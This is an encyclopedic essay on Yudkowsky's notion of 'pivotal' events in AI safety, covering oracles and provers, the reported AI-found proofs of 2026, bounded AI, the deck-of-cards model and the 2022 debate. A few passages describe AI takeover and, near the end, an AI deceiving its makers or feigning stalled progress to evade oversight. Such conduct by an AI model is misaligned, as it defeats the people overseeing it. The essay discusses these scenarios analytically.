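Some people have looked for uses for oracles and theorem provers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) surveyed research on oracles partly because a superintelligent question-answerer might help with value alignment. The forum post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* was an attempt to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. The post estimated that only two or three of the uses would be practical with systems built "before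 the singularity". A commenter doubted that people could even state some of the problems formally without a strongly superhuman AI. A few practical uses would show that provers can help, but Yudkowsky was asking for a use that changes the whole situation.

The most promising theorems may be ones about particular AI systems. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post by Mateusz from Convergence Analysis, quotes a proposal called "guaranteed safe AI" that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that an AI meets the specification within the model. A provability oracle could be very useful for the verification. But the certificate is only as reliable as the model and the specification, which people would still have to write.

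### The proofs of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

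Their checks had much in common with Yudkowsky's verifier, and nobody had to rely on Claude's or Alpöge's honesty. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge did not choose the wording. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, some written in other programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false result.

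Mathematicians also learned little more than the oracle's single bit, since they knew that the hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Unlike the imagined verifier, Lean's users keep the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find and explain the new ideas in it.

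Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another within hours. This is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of n rows and n columns. A similar quantity, the determinant, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as fast as some fixed power of n. The conjecture was that no such method exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's result as a minimum size of

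exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

for any circuit that computes the permanent. Here Ω means "at least some constant times". A fixed power of n, such as n^k, equals exp(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every fixed k, the permanent needs more steps than any such power allows. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both are far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof.

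These results support Yudkowsky's judgement about theorems. *Pivotal act* has always listed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, along with a cure for cancer, among the events that would not matter enough. The hypothesis has now been proved, and people who want to align an AI or stop a dangerous one face the same problems as before. VP ≠ VNP does not help them either. Romero wrote that the Riemann proof "changes everything", which may well be true of mathematics, but Yudkowsky wanted to exclude revolutions in a single science.

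A theorem could still matter a great deal if people could use something in its proof. For example, a proof that P equals NP might include a fast method for solving a huge range of practical problems. That method would matter far more than knowing that the theorem is true. None of the proofs of November 2026 provides anything comparable.

An AI's ability to find these proofs is more important than the theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. Yudkowsky's examples do not cover this kind of news. He imagined an AI allowed to work on one problem, and asked what the answer would be worth.

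The AIs that prove theorems in 2026 are general systems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training or prompts for the subject. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. In August Anthropic described how a research version of Claude, asked to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis, failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians knew that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function lie where he predicted, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

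This makes the condition about authority harder to apply. Yudkowsky wrote of the tasks that an AI "is authorized to perform", as if each AI had a fixed list, but one user can ask a general model for a proof while another asks the same model to write software. If its makers limit what it does in a particular setting, only that use of the model becomes irrelevant. Judging the whole model means considering everything that its makers and users might let it do.

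Skill at proving theorems would not make a narrow program an advanced agent. But Claude's work on VP ≠ VNP included writing a paper and a large amount of code, and *Advanced agent properties* lists programming ability as a possible route to self-improvement. The work therefore shows that Claude combines strong mathematical ability with at least one of the other abilities on Yudkowsky's list, though it does not show that Claude could change the course of history.

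The AI companies have built something closer to Alice's last proposal in the dialogue than to the oracle. Their models can suggest theorems as well as prove them, and people read what they write. Bob's estimate that MIRI's field would gain only a week or a month does not apply to these models, because they can help decide what to prove. His objection still holds, since no verifier can check whether a suggested research direction is good. People were still choosing the main problems in 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

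The history makes Yudkowsky's example less useful as a guide to policy. A company that wanted a superhuman prover with no other abilities would now have to build it on purpose, and general models already prove famous theorems. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, because he never predicted that single-purpose provers would come first.

### Later attempts at the same threshold

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post from early 2025, proposes the term "strategically superhuman" to mark the point at which an AI can decide humanity's future. The term describes AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over several years. The post favors this term over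 "AGI" because an AI can be dangerous without being good at everything. For example, an AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay someone to do it.

The author argued that humanity loses when somebody creates such an agent without giving it goals compatible with human interests or enforcing limits on its capabilities. From then on, people would be "more like pawns than players", even if nothing terrible happened immediately.

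A commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop that met neither condition and had very little money, and argued that humanity surely would not have lost because of it. The author replied that strategic ability depends on an agent's situation, so an agent without resources is not strategically superhuman, however well it reasons. Resources play a role here similar to that of authority in Yudkowsky's definition, but they are a better guide to an AI that ignores its instructions, because they are what the AI actually has rather than what its makers permit.

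Another commenter noted that if people use AI tools to become better strategists, an agent has to be more capable to surpass them, and people might stay ahead for a long time. The author accepted this in principle but expected AIs to be able to adopt most of the same improvements.

The two thresholds classify some AIs differently. The post's author claimed that existential risk from AI would come no sooner than agents with human-level strategic skill. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to design proteins and develop nanotechnology could be pivotal "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels", even if it had no talent for politics. They disagreed partly about whether technical skill can replace the cooperation of other people. "Strategically superhuman" also describes only danger, so it does not help anyone decide which AI would be worth building.

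Mateusz addressed that question with the idea of "bounded AI", which can have large effects within a chosen domain but not outside it. He described a "Goldilocks Zone" in which an AI is capable enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence, but lacks the combination of abilities that would make it catastrophically dangerous. For example, an AI that searches for new drugs would understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but would be poor at persuasion and unable to copy itself to other computers.

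This resembles Yudkowsky's open problem, but Yudkowsky required a use that would resolve the dilemma, while Mateusz required enough benefits to make people willing to give up more dangerous AI. If the benefits fell short, or if a few developers wanted more, somebody would still build an unbounded AI. A commenter raised this objection and argued that a bounded AI project should aim for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky raised the same objection to a world that builds only provability oracles. Bounded AI has a better answer to it, because most people value a working drug more than a proof.

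Mateusz excluded automating alignment research as a whole from the plan, because people understand the subject too poorly to set safe limits, but allowed for AIs that do parts of it. This exclusion removes one of the most direct ways a limited AI might help resolve the dilemma.

He did not claim to know whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. Part of his case was that AI models in early 2025 had very uneven abilities. For example, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. He also cited AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system that was already useful and bounded. AlphaFold is still good evidence that a narrow AI can be valuable. It has part of the protein skill in Yudkowsky's example but lacks the engineering ability to turn that skill into nanotechnology. The provers of 2026 are less encouraging, because they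 achieved superhuman results in a narrow field without being narrow systems.

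## The original definition of a pivotal event

Yudkowsky originally defined "pivotal" events as those "that will make a large difference a billion years later", particularly the development of sufficiently advanced AIs. This definition survives in a forum comment.

### Three tests

A pivotal event "upsets the current gameboard", and Yudkowsky gave three ways in which it might do so:

- It "decisively settles a win or loss".
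- It "drastically changes the probability" of a win or loss.
- It "changes the future conditions under which a win or loss is determined".

All three cover losses as well as wins, so an AI that destroyed humanity would count as pivotal, as would one that saved it. When Yudkowsky meant only the good kind, he had to add a word like "positive", as when he asks in the older text what "pivotal positive accomplishment" a limited AI could achieve.

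An event can settle the outcome without changing its probability much. Suppose humanity already has a 99% chance of losing when somebody builds a misaligned AI that takes over the world. The takeover makes the loss certain, but it raises its probability by only one percentage point.

The test about future conditions is the loosest, because it has no word like "decisively" or "drastically" and almost any event, such as a new law or a new company, changes the conditions a little. It only makes sense together with the requirement of a large difference a billion years later. It also covers events that change what people should do next, even if nobody can tell whether the odds have improved. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of winning while several companies race to build AGI, and still has a 20% chance after one government takes over all their projects. The outcome now depends on that government,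 and anyone who had a plan for influencing the companies needs a new one.

### The lists of examples

The older text lists six pivotal events, two borderline ones and five that are not pivotal. Yudkowsky did not match them to the three tests, but the definition suggests the following matches.

| Event | Yudkowsky's verdict | How it fares on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over the universe | Pivotal | Settles a loss |
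| A very detailed brain scan reveals the brain's algorithms and soon leads to a misaligned AI | Pivotal | Settles a loss, through the AI that follows |
| The best enhanced people become far smarter than anyone unenhanced | Pivotal | Changes the conditions, and may sharply change the odds |
| Somebody uploads humans and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's | Pivotal | Changes the conditions, and may sharply change the odds |
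| Somebody prevents all hostile superintelligences | Pivotal | Sharply lowers the probability of a loss |
| Somebody develops nanotechnology that leads directly to another good event on the list | Pivotal | Depends on the event it leads to |
| A world government closely monitors "dangerous" technologies | Borderline | Changes the conditions, perhaps not for long |
| A widely used gene therapy brings everyone up to at least IQ 120 | Borderline | May improve the odds, but perhaps not sharply |
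| Somebody cures cancer | Not pivotal | Fails all three |
| Somebody proves the Riemann Hypothesis | Not pivotal | Fails all three |
| A costly, unreliable treatment adds 5 IQ points | Not pivotal | Fails all three |
| Somebody makes a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal | Fails all three |
| Self-driving cars put professional drivers out of work | Not pivotal | Fails all three |

Uploading a person means scanning their brain and running a simulation of it on a computer, so the uploading entry and the brain-scan disaster involve much the same technology. They differ in what people do with the scan. The older list put them side by side because it sorted events by size, regardless of whether they were good.

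The original definition did not require a pivotal event to be good. In the entry on preventing hostile superintelligences, Yudkowsky added that "in the nice case" the prevention would be temporary and do only acceptable damage. This implies that there are worse cases, in which somebody prevents hostile superintelligences permanently or does terrible damage in the process. Those events would still have been pivotal under the original definition.

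Nanotechnology counts as pivotal only if it gives its operators a "direct route" to human enhancement, the prevention of hostile AIs or something similar. Without the word "direct", the definition would include almost any powerful technology, because somebody could always imagine a chain of events in which it averts disaster.

Yudkowsky lists a cure for cancer as non-pivotal, even though it would save millions of lives. He comments that it is "good for you, but it didn't resolve the value alignment problem". The revised page, Arbital's *Pivotal act*, applies the same standard to harm. In one example, a fault makes self-driving cars everywhere deliberately run over pedestrians. This is not pivotal because people bury the dead and carry on, and the long-term future is much the same.

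Making a billion dollars on the stock market is harder to classify than curing cancer, because the money could be spent on alignment research, which might raise the chance of a win. But the research would be pivotal only if it succeeded on a large scale, and the profit doesn't guarantee that.

The world government is, surprisingly, only borderline. On a literal reading it passes the test about future conditions, because one government would decide which technologies anyone could develop. Yudkowsky didn't explain his doubt, but there are at least two good reasons for it. The government might watch the wrong technologies, and his quotation marks around "dangerous" suggest that he had this in mind. It might also collapse, after which people could build dangerous AIs again. With a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last a hundred years on average. That delay would matter a great deal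 if people used it to solve alignment, but otherwise very little.

The 2021 revision of the page puts the two disasters in a separate list of existential catastrophes. It also introduces the entries on uploading, preventing hostile superintelligences and nanotechnology with the words "a limited Task AGI that can". The older list does not include these words, so it leaves open who or what would cause these events.

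### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The forum comment quotes the older page's list, including its brief entry on uploading, but not the worked example of uploading. One copy of the comment marks an omission between the definition and the lists, where the revised page has this example and a comparison with a deck of cards. Both passages are probably older than the 2021 edit, since the editor described a change to the definition and did not mention new examples. But their wording may have changed, and the revised page is the only evidence of their details.

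The example begins with a "behaviorist genie", which Arbital's index defines as an advanced agent "forbidden to model minds in too much detail". One reason for such a rule is the risk of what the index calls "mindcrime", in which an AI that simulates people very accurately might create conscious beings inside itself and make vast numbers of them suffer. The rule would also make it harder for the AI to manipulate its users.

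This genie can still build nanotechnology. Its users tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it does so without simulating whole brains as a test. The users then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

Each researcher lives through 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for every day that passes outside. Between them, the fifty do almost 1,400 years of work a day. Each lives through a century in less than four days, and more than 800 years in a 30-day month. Yudkowsky expected the uploads to do "decades or centuries" of unhurried work on alignment, which at this speed would take somewhere between a day and a few weeks.

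Half a million researchers working at normal speed would put in the same number of hours, but Yudkowsky had a reason to prefer the fifty. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that work on friendly AI (FAI) depends more on mathematics and insight than work on unfriendly AI does. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains why this matters. If each insight builds on the one before, people cannot do the steps at the same time, so adding people helps less than it would on a task they can divide. The half a million would still have only one day of working time per calendar day in which to build on each other's ideas.

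The speed helps much less with experiments. A laboratory test that takes a day would seem to the researchers to take about 27 years, and they would wait almost three hours for a computer to finish one second of work. The uploads would therefore be best at theory, which was most of what MIRI did in 2015. If alignment depended on training large AI systems and observing them, the uploads would spend most of their time waiting.

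Uploading the fifty researchers clearly passes the test about future conditions. Before the upload, they are racing everyone else at the same speed. Afterwards they have "practically-unlimited time to check their work", and the best strategy is to protect them and wait for their answer. The upload also passes the test about probability if the researchers are likely to succeed. Yudkowsky thought their work could plausibly decide the outcome by itself.

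Uploading the researchers does not guarantee a win, because they still have to solve alignment and may fail. For instance, all fifty might make the same mistake and, after talking only to each other for centuries, have nobody new to point it out. The uploading also doesn't stop anyone else from building an AI. If a rival finished a hostile one the next day, the researchers would have had 27 subjective years, which might not be enough. So a pivotal event does not have to slow down other projects, although many people later used the term as if it did.

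### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces and many other cards. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

He was answering people who argued that companies would build voice-operated assistants instead of general AIs, because consumers want assistants. He replied that AI development would continue after those assistants were built, and that they would not prevent anyone from building a general AI later.

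Yudkowsky did not put the comparison into symbols, but it is easy to do. Let g be the chance that any given draw is a red ace, b the chance that it is a black ace, and j the chance that it is a joker that stops the game for good. The chance of any other card is then n = 1 − b − g − j. To get a red ace first, the dealer has to draw some number of other cards, perhaps none, and then a red ace:

P(red ace first) = g + ng + n²g + … = g/(1 − n) = g/(b + g + j)

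The other cards affect how long the game lasts, which is 1/(b + g + j) draws on average, but not how it ends.

An example is a deck of 100 cards with one red ace, nine black aces and no jokers, where each card is shuffled back in after it is drawn.

| Deck | Red ace first | Black ace first | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red ace, 9 black aces, 90 other cards | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| The same with 900 more other cards | 10% | 90% | 100 |
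| The first deck with 10 of the other cards replaced by jokers | 5% | 45% | 5 |
| 9 red aces, 1 black ace, 90 other cards | 90% | 10% | 10 |

Shuffling the cards back in simplifies the sums, but the result for the extra cards doesn't depend on it. If the dealer goes through the deck once, each of the ten aces is equally likely to come first, however many other cards lie between them, so the red one comes first one time in ten.

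The jokers reduce the chance of a red ace as much as the chance of a black one, so Yudkowsky called a card that permanently prevents aces significant but "not necessarily good". By his own account of the end states, such a card would probably be bad, because extinction would be the only end state left. That may be why he wanted the prevention of hostile superintelligences to be temporary. Removing only the black aces would be better still, because b would be zero and, if there were no jokers, a red ace would be certain to come first.

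A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues after it. Yudkowsky used this card to illustrate what the uploaded researchers might achieve. A card that only raises the share from 50% to 51% is not pivotal. The first card changes the odds of a good outcome from 1:9 to 9:1, which multiplies them by 81. The second multiplies them by about 1.04.

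These two cases are too far apart to help much with anything between them. A card that raised the chance from 30% to 50% would be worth twenty of the smaller improvements, but Yudkowsky did not say whether it would be pivotal. He thought people had to judge such cases by their character because nobody could put solid numbers on them.

Small improvements can also add up. Eighty cards that each added one percentage point would take the deck from 10% to 90%, though none would be pivotal. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objected to the term on these grounds, arguing that it creates "an artificial and confusing discontinuity" between actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe mainly by adding many layers of protection, even if a team of heroic firefighters might save it in an emergency. The commenter also challenged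 readers to name any pivotal events from the past three billion years.

Another commenter defended the term, arguing that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process will lead to a good future without some major, deliberate action. The commenter considered the lack of earlier examples weak evidence because AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, and added that a general warning against heroism does not help people recognise an exception. The critic replied that a smooth path could exist if developers had growing reasons of their own to make AIs aligned, perhaps because aligned systems worked better, but did not claim that these reasons would be enough.

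The deck example doesn't resolve this argument, because it works equally well with one large change or eighty small ones. The argument depends on whether eighty small improvements are available. A third participant doubted that they are, and thought that many vague plans would fail to end the period of danger even in combination. If that is right, little is lost by ignoring small gains. Otherwise, a definition that judges one event at a time will make every step of a successful programme of gradual work look worthless.

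### When delay changes the odds

Yudkowsky wrote that a card that makes the dealing 1% slower or faster would not be significant. Speed makes no difference in the formula because the chances are the same on every draw. This assumption is the least realistic part of the comparison. If people keep working on alignment while the cards are dealt, the share of red aces may rise, which would give a slower game a better chance of ending well.

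Suppose the dealer draws one card a month. The share of red aces starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a year, while the total number of aces stays the same. In the deck with 90 other cards, the first ace appears after 10 months on average and has about a 12% chance of being red. With the 900 extra cards, it appears after 100 months on average and has about a 27% chance of being red. The extra cards now affect the chance that the first ace is red, even though none of them is an ace.

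Companies that built voice assistants instead of general AIs could help in this way if the assistants took up time and talent that would otherwise have gone into more dangerous systems. The companies could also do harm by bringing in money that pays for those systems. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out the possibility that they help, because it shows only that assistants don't prevent a general AI.

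He was still right that a 1% slowdown is insignificant. It would turn 100 months into 101 and add less than a fifth of a percentage point to the share of red aces. But that is because the slowdown is small, and a long delay could be pivotal. At two points a year, the share would take forty years to rise from 10% to 90%. The uploaded researchers would live through forty years in about 35 hours, so if they made the same progress per year they experienced, their work would be equivalent to a very long delay for everyone else.

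Yudkowsky's 2013 argument about economic growth relies on the odds of a good outcome changing with time. He thought slower growth would be good news because it "lengthens the deadline to UFAI", or unfriendly AI, and leaves more time for safety work. But delay is harmful if the odds are getting worse, for example because careless developers are catching up with careful ones.

A delay also needs a plan for using the time. Another comment on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* gives the example of a plan that will produce a win if humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. An act must then secure at least six years to be enough. Without such a plan, a six-year delay only postpones the danger. The commenter preferred acts that would let people wait as long as they needed, because a plan to achieve something very new in a fixed number of years is likely to run late.

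## Why the term was kept narrow

Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the word "pivotal". Once somebody shows that a project matters less than its supporters hoped, the supporters are tempted to reply that it could still be "relevant" indirectly. He therefore made "pivotal" a guarded term, meaning one that its makers deliberately define narrowly and ask others not to widen. The passages explaining this survive only in the 2021 text but, like its worked examples, are probably older.

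### Guarded terms

Arbital's *Guarded definition* illustrates the idea with a dispute about biology. Alice argues that all selection is "natural selection" because everything happens within nature, so a programme in evolutionary biology should pay for her study of how shoppers choose food in a supermarket. Bob's group drops the old term and uses "ecologically natural selection" for cases such as birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that this also covers supermarkets, she commits "an extreme discourtesy". Bob coined the new term only because she had blurred the old one, and if she blurs this one too, he has no term left that covers only cases like the birds.

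Under the rule, a doubtful case counts only if the people who reserved the term agree that it does. They can veto a use of the term, but Alice can still argue that supermarkets deserve study, as long as she makes the case on its merits and does not rely on another field's reputation.

Some readers resented the veto. In a comment on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one argued that rudeness depends on wide social agreement, so a writer cannot make something rude by announcing that it is. Someone else asked how a field could ever have precise terms if ordinary conversation always made them less precise, and suggested simply asking readers not to use the term to mean X and to pass the request on to their own readers.

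The request is the better form. When Yudkowsky wrote the page, hardly anyone else was using Arbital, so no community could have agreed to the norm. According to a comment on *Guarded definition*, people usually stretch terms out of confusion, which a clear definition can fix without any appeal to manners. But Yudkowsky had in mind someone who understands the definition and has a reason to stretch it, and a definition does less to restrain that person.

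### The argument about pools

Anything can be relevant to the fate of the world with enough imagination. Arbital's *Pivotal act* jokes that Google Maps could help researchers drive to work faster, and that somebody could use a painted rock to bash in the chassis of a hostile superintelligence. More serious claims often have a similar weakness, because at some point in the argument the project becomes "an input into a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs. The provability oracle, for example, would advance mathematics, which can be useful for alignment.

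Yudkowsky's case against such claims has four steps:

1. The project adds something to a pool, such as mathematical knowledge, world economic growth or goodwill between nations.
2. Many other things add to the same pool, so it would be nearly as full without the project.
3. The pool is only one of the influences on whether humanity wins.
4. The project therefore supplies a small share of a limited effect.

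If a project makes up a share s of the pool, and the whole pool raises the chance of a win by e, then the project raises that chance by about s × e. For example, if all the mathematics of the next decade raised the chance by 5 percentage points, a project that supplied a thousandth of that mathematics would raise it by 0.005 percentage points.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with the genie that uploads fifty researchers. Without the genie there would be no uploads, so their entire effect would be due to it. If alignment needs fast, unhurried research, that effect could decide the outcome.

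Being unique cannot be enough, however, because a provability oracle might also be unique. The uploads also contribute to a pool, which is all research on alignment, but they contribute a much larger share than the oracle does. Fifty people running at 10,000 times normal speed do 500,000 years of work in a calendar year. If a thousand other researchers worked on alignment at ordinary speed, the uploads would still do 99.8% of the total.

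The oracle's problem also differs somewhat from the one the pool argument describes. Its share of mathematical progress might be large, as Bob grants in the dialogue, but alignment researchers had few exact theorems for it to check. Either a small share or a weak link to the outcome is enough to defeat a claim that something is pivotal.

The formula also assumes that every addition to the pool counts about the same, which may not be true of goodwill between nations. If a treaty on AI is one signature short, a small improvement in relations with one country could decide whether it comes into force. Someone who can show that the world is close to such a threshold has a real argument that a small contribution matters. If they can only say that it might be close, they have to multiply the value of crossing the threshold by the chance that this particular contribution would be decisive, which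 is usually small.

Even 0.005 of a percentage point would be worth a great deal if the whole future is at stake. But those stakes multiply the effect of every project, so they cancel out when a funder compares projects. Indirect arguments are so tempting because almost any project looks important when its effect is multiplied by a billion years. Yudkowsky wanted people to look for "the largest lowest-hanging fruit", and knowing that a project has some effect greater than zero does not help to find it.

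### The grants for "AI safety"

His most detailed example is a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers respond with papers they know they can finish, such as one on driverless cars putting lorry drivers out of work and another on who is legally liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. Both are much easier to write than a paper on how to make an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers.

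If the funder objects that lost driving jobs will not end the world, the applicant can answer that unemployment might slow economic growth, that slower growth would make countries more hostile to each other, and that this hostility would make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but driving jobs are one of many factors in world growth, and growth is one of many factors in how countries get along.

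The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that slower growth would probably be good news. If he was right, at least one step in the applicant's chain has the opposite effect, and a successful policy to protect growth might do slight harm. Long indirect arguments often have this problem, which is a stronger reason to distrust them than the small size of the effect.

Yudkowsky called the applicant's move a "bait-and-switch". The applicant makes "AI safety" sound as important as anything can be by invoking an AI that might turn every galaxy within reach into paperclips, then switches to work whose effect on that danger is doubtful.

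If indirect arguments count, a huge range of topics becomes eligible, and researchers will choose among them by the standards they already use. They will pick subjects that unnerve no one and reliably lead to a publication. Even if every paper is sound, the funder will be paying for "very standard research" that universities would have produced anyway.

Yudkowsky objected to the label and did not deny that unemployment and industrial accidents are bad. A careful funder might have avoided the problem by asking for research on controlling AIs smarter than people. A guarded term helps mainly once the broad label is in use and people are competing for money under it.

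### Judging without numbers

Sorting projects into pivotal and not pivotal would be unnecessary if somebody could put "solid numbers" on how much each one improves the chance of a good future. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, and concluded that people had some reason to judge by the character of an act. This makes sense when the judges have an interest in the answer, because a direct route to a good outcome has fewer uncertain steps for them to overestimate. If a supporter gives each of five steps twice its true probability, the final estimate is 32 times too high.

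The strict definition does much less to stop people from exaggerating a plan's chance of success. A grand plan with one chance in a million of working still aims at a pivotal act, because the definition concerns what happens if the plan succeeds. Its supporters can oversell it through overconfidence alone, without a strained argument for its relevance. The definition therefore constrains modest projects most.

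Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect that a search for pivotal acts would find something. He drew on what he called adequacy theory, his way of reasoning about whether a society has already taken its best opportunities. He argued that when a hugely important problem is neglected, a barrier often keeps people from working on it, and that barrier may be conceptual. Some problems are frightening because nobody knows whether any progress is possible. His example was the problem of describing an AI that rewrites itself and provably keeps its goals. Researchers tend to turn away from such problems and choose ones like driverless cars, where they can be sure of a paper when they apply for the grant.

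Yudkowsky argued that although the hard problem may be too hard, the paper on driverless cars would be a good choice only if no other neglected problem offered a better return. This is correct, but the argument is conditional and leaves open whether a better problem exists.

Whether the hard problem is the better choice depends on the chance of solving it. Suppose a solution would raise the chance of a win by 20 percentage points, and the easy paper would raise it by a thousandth of a point. If a research team has a 1% chance of solving the hard problem, its work is worth 0.2 of a point on average, or 200 times as much as the paper. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the work is worth only a fifth as much as the paper. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people avoid a problem out of fear or because they have good reason to think it hopeless. Neglect is a reason to look more closely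 at a problem, but the decision to work on it still depends on an estimate that nobody can make with confidence.

Small but certain gains are a harder case for the policy than hopeless problems. By Yudkowsky's definition, a gain of one percentage point is not pivotal, however desirable it may be. Suppose a funder can afford either one bold project or three modest ones. The bold project has a 4% chance of raising the probability of a win by 50 points, an average gain of 2 points. Each modest project is certain to add 1 point, so the three together add 3 points, though none of them is pivotal.

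No paper about lorry drivers comes close to a full percentage point. Yudkowsky's examples thus fall into three groups: game-changing acts, solid improvements, and work with almost no effect. He called the first group "pivotal" and everything else "not pivotal". Because no term distinguished solid improvements from the papers on driverless cars, even honest people with a solid improvement to offer had a reason to call it "pivotal".

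Keeping the term narrow is easy to defend as a rule for honest argument. It stops people from winning support with one claim and using it for another, and it implies nothing about whether a project that isn't pivotal deserves money. *Pivotal act* goes further and describes a policy of concentrating effort on pivotal acts and on preventing existential catastrophes. Its "obvious utilitarian argument" is that a big positive impact is better than a small one. That argument is sufficient only when the options are equally likely to work and require the same resources. The policy is a claim about value, and it needs evidence that pivotal acts are achievable and that small gains are scarce or do not add up.

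### The objections of June 2022

Raemon's LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dated 7 June 2022, reminded readers of the strict definition and started an argument over whether to use the term at all. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the term, mainly against a critic who preferred layered safety, like that of a nuclear power station, to heroic plans.

The critic called the term a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Thinking up a single act that would end the danger from AI, such as releasing tiny robots that destroy the world's AI chips, is a tidier problem than reducing the risk, but it may be harder than making many parts of the system somewhat safer.

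Bensinger thought that concrete plans only look harder than vague ones. People who describe an actual sequence of events have to face its trade-offs and unpleasant facts, while a vague plan can feel hopeful because nobody has examined it. This is a fair point about vague plans, but it doesn't apply to gradual plans that are specific. For example, a proposal to have outside inspectors test every large AI before its release is gradual, and people can examine its weak points as closely as those of any heroic scheme.

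Bensinger argued that a general suspicion of heroics cannot settle a particular case. The critic called this a caricature, and agreed that a SWAT team would have prevented the Chernobyl disaster if it had stormed the control room, shot everyone and shut the plant down safely. The critic claimed only that most safety comes from other kinds of measures, including in AI.

Heroics seldom work, which is a reason to start out doubtful about a heroic plan, but the details of the plan can strengthen or remove that doubt. For AI, the most important detail is whether people will be able to learn from smaller failures. Nuclear engineers could, because most reactor faults do not destroy the world. If people cannot recover from the first serious failure of an advanced AI, layers of protection that engineers have never tested against such a system deserve much less trust.

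*Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post from the same month, traces the disagreement to this question. People who expect AI to cross a sudden threshold think that systems before it will be harmless but useless for alignment, while those after it will be useful but deadly. They divide acts the same way, into weak and pivotal. If progress is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive its makers but is still bad at it. Developers who keep testing for deception could notice the change, pause, and study the system. They would probably have more than one try. The post adds that continuity "does not solve alignment".

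One reply to the post objected that an AI might go from the level of a small child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous but far too fast for people to use. The post's author answered that developers with proper oversight could still stop partway. Someone else pointed out that an AI might pretend to have stopped improving until it was strong enough not to care. So whether progress is mathematically continuous matters less than whether people can see what is happening and react in time.

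Another reply addressed the hope of keeping a world in which no single AI can kill everyone. Defenders would have to be ready for engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to trick governments into nuclear war, and threats nobody has listed. With ten independent threats and a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten is about 60%. The commenter granted that humanity would probably survive most single failures, so its chance of survival would be higher than that. Still, gradual safety work has to succeed in many places, which weakens the assumption that it is the cautious choice.

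The critic preferred to think about "steering forces", such as profit, culture or the usefulness of a theory, and about who or what could apply them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a middle position, in which many people could cause a pivotal change through many separate acts.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about keeping the term narrow. One participant wrote that anyone who dislikes the idea of a pivotal act should simply not use it, "rather than water-down the word". The critic did not object to that, and also saw value in asking what safe end any plan leads to, but rejected the assumption that "many small changes generally don't add up". People can therefore keep the strict meaning for the sake of honesty and still reject the strategy that Yudkowsky built on it.

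### A less tempting word

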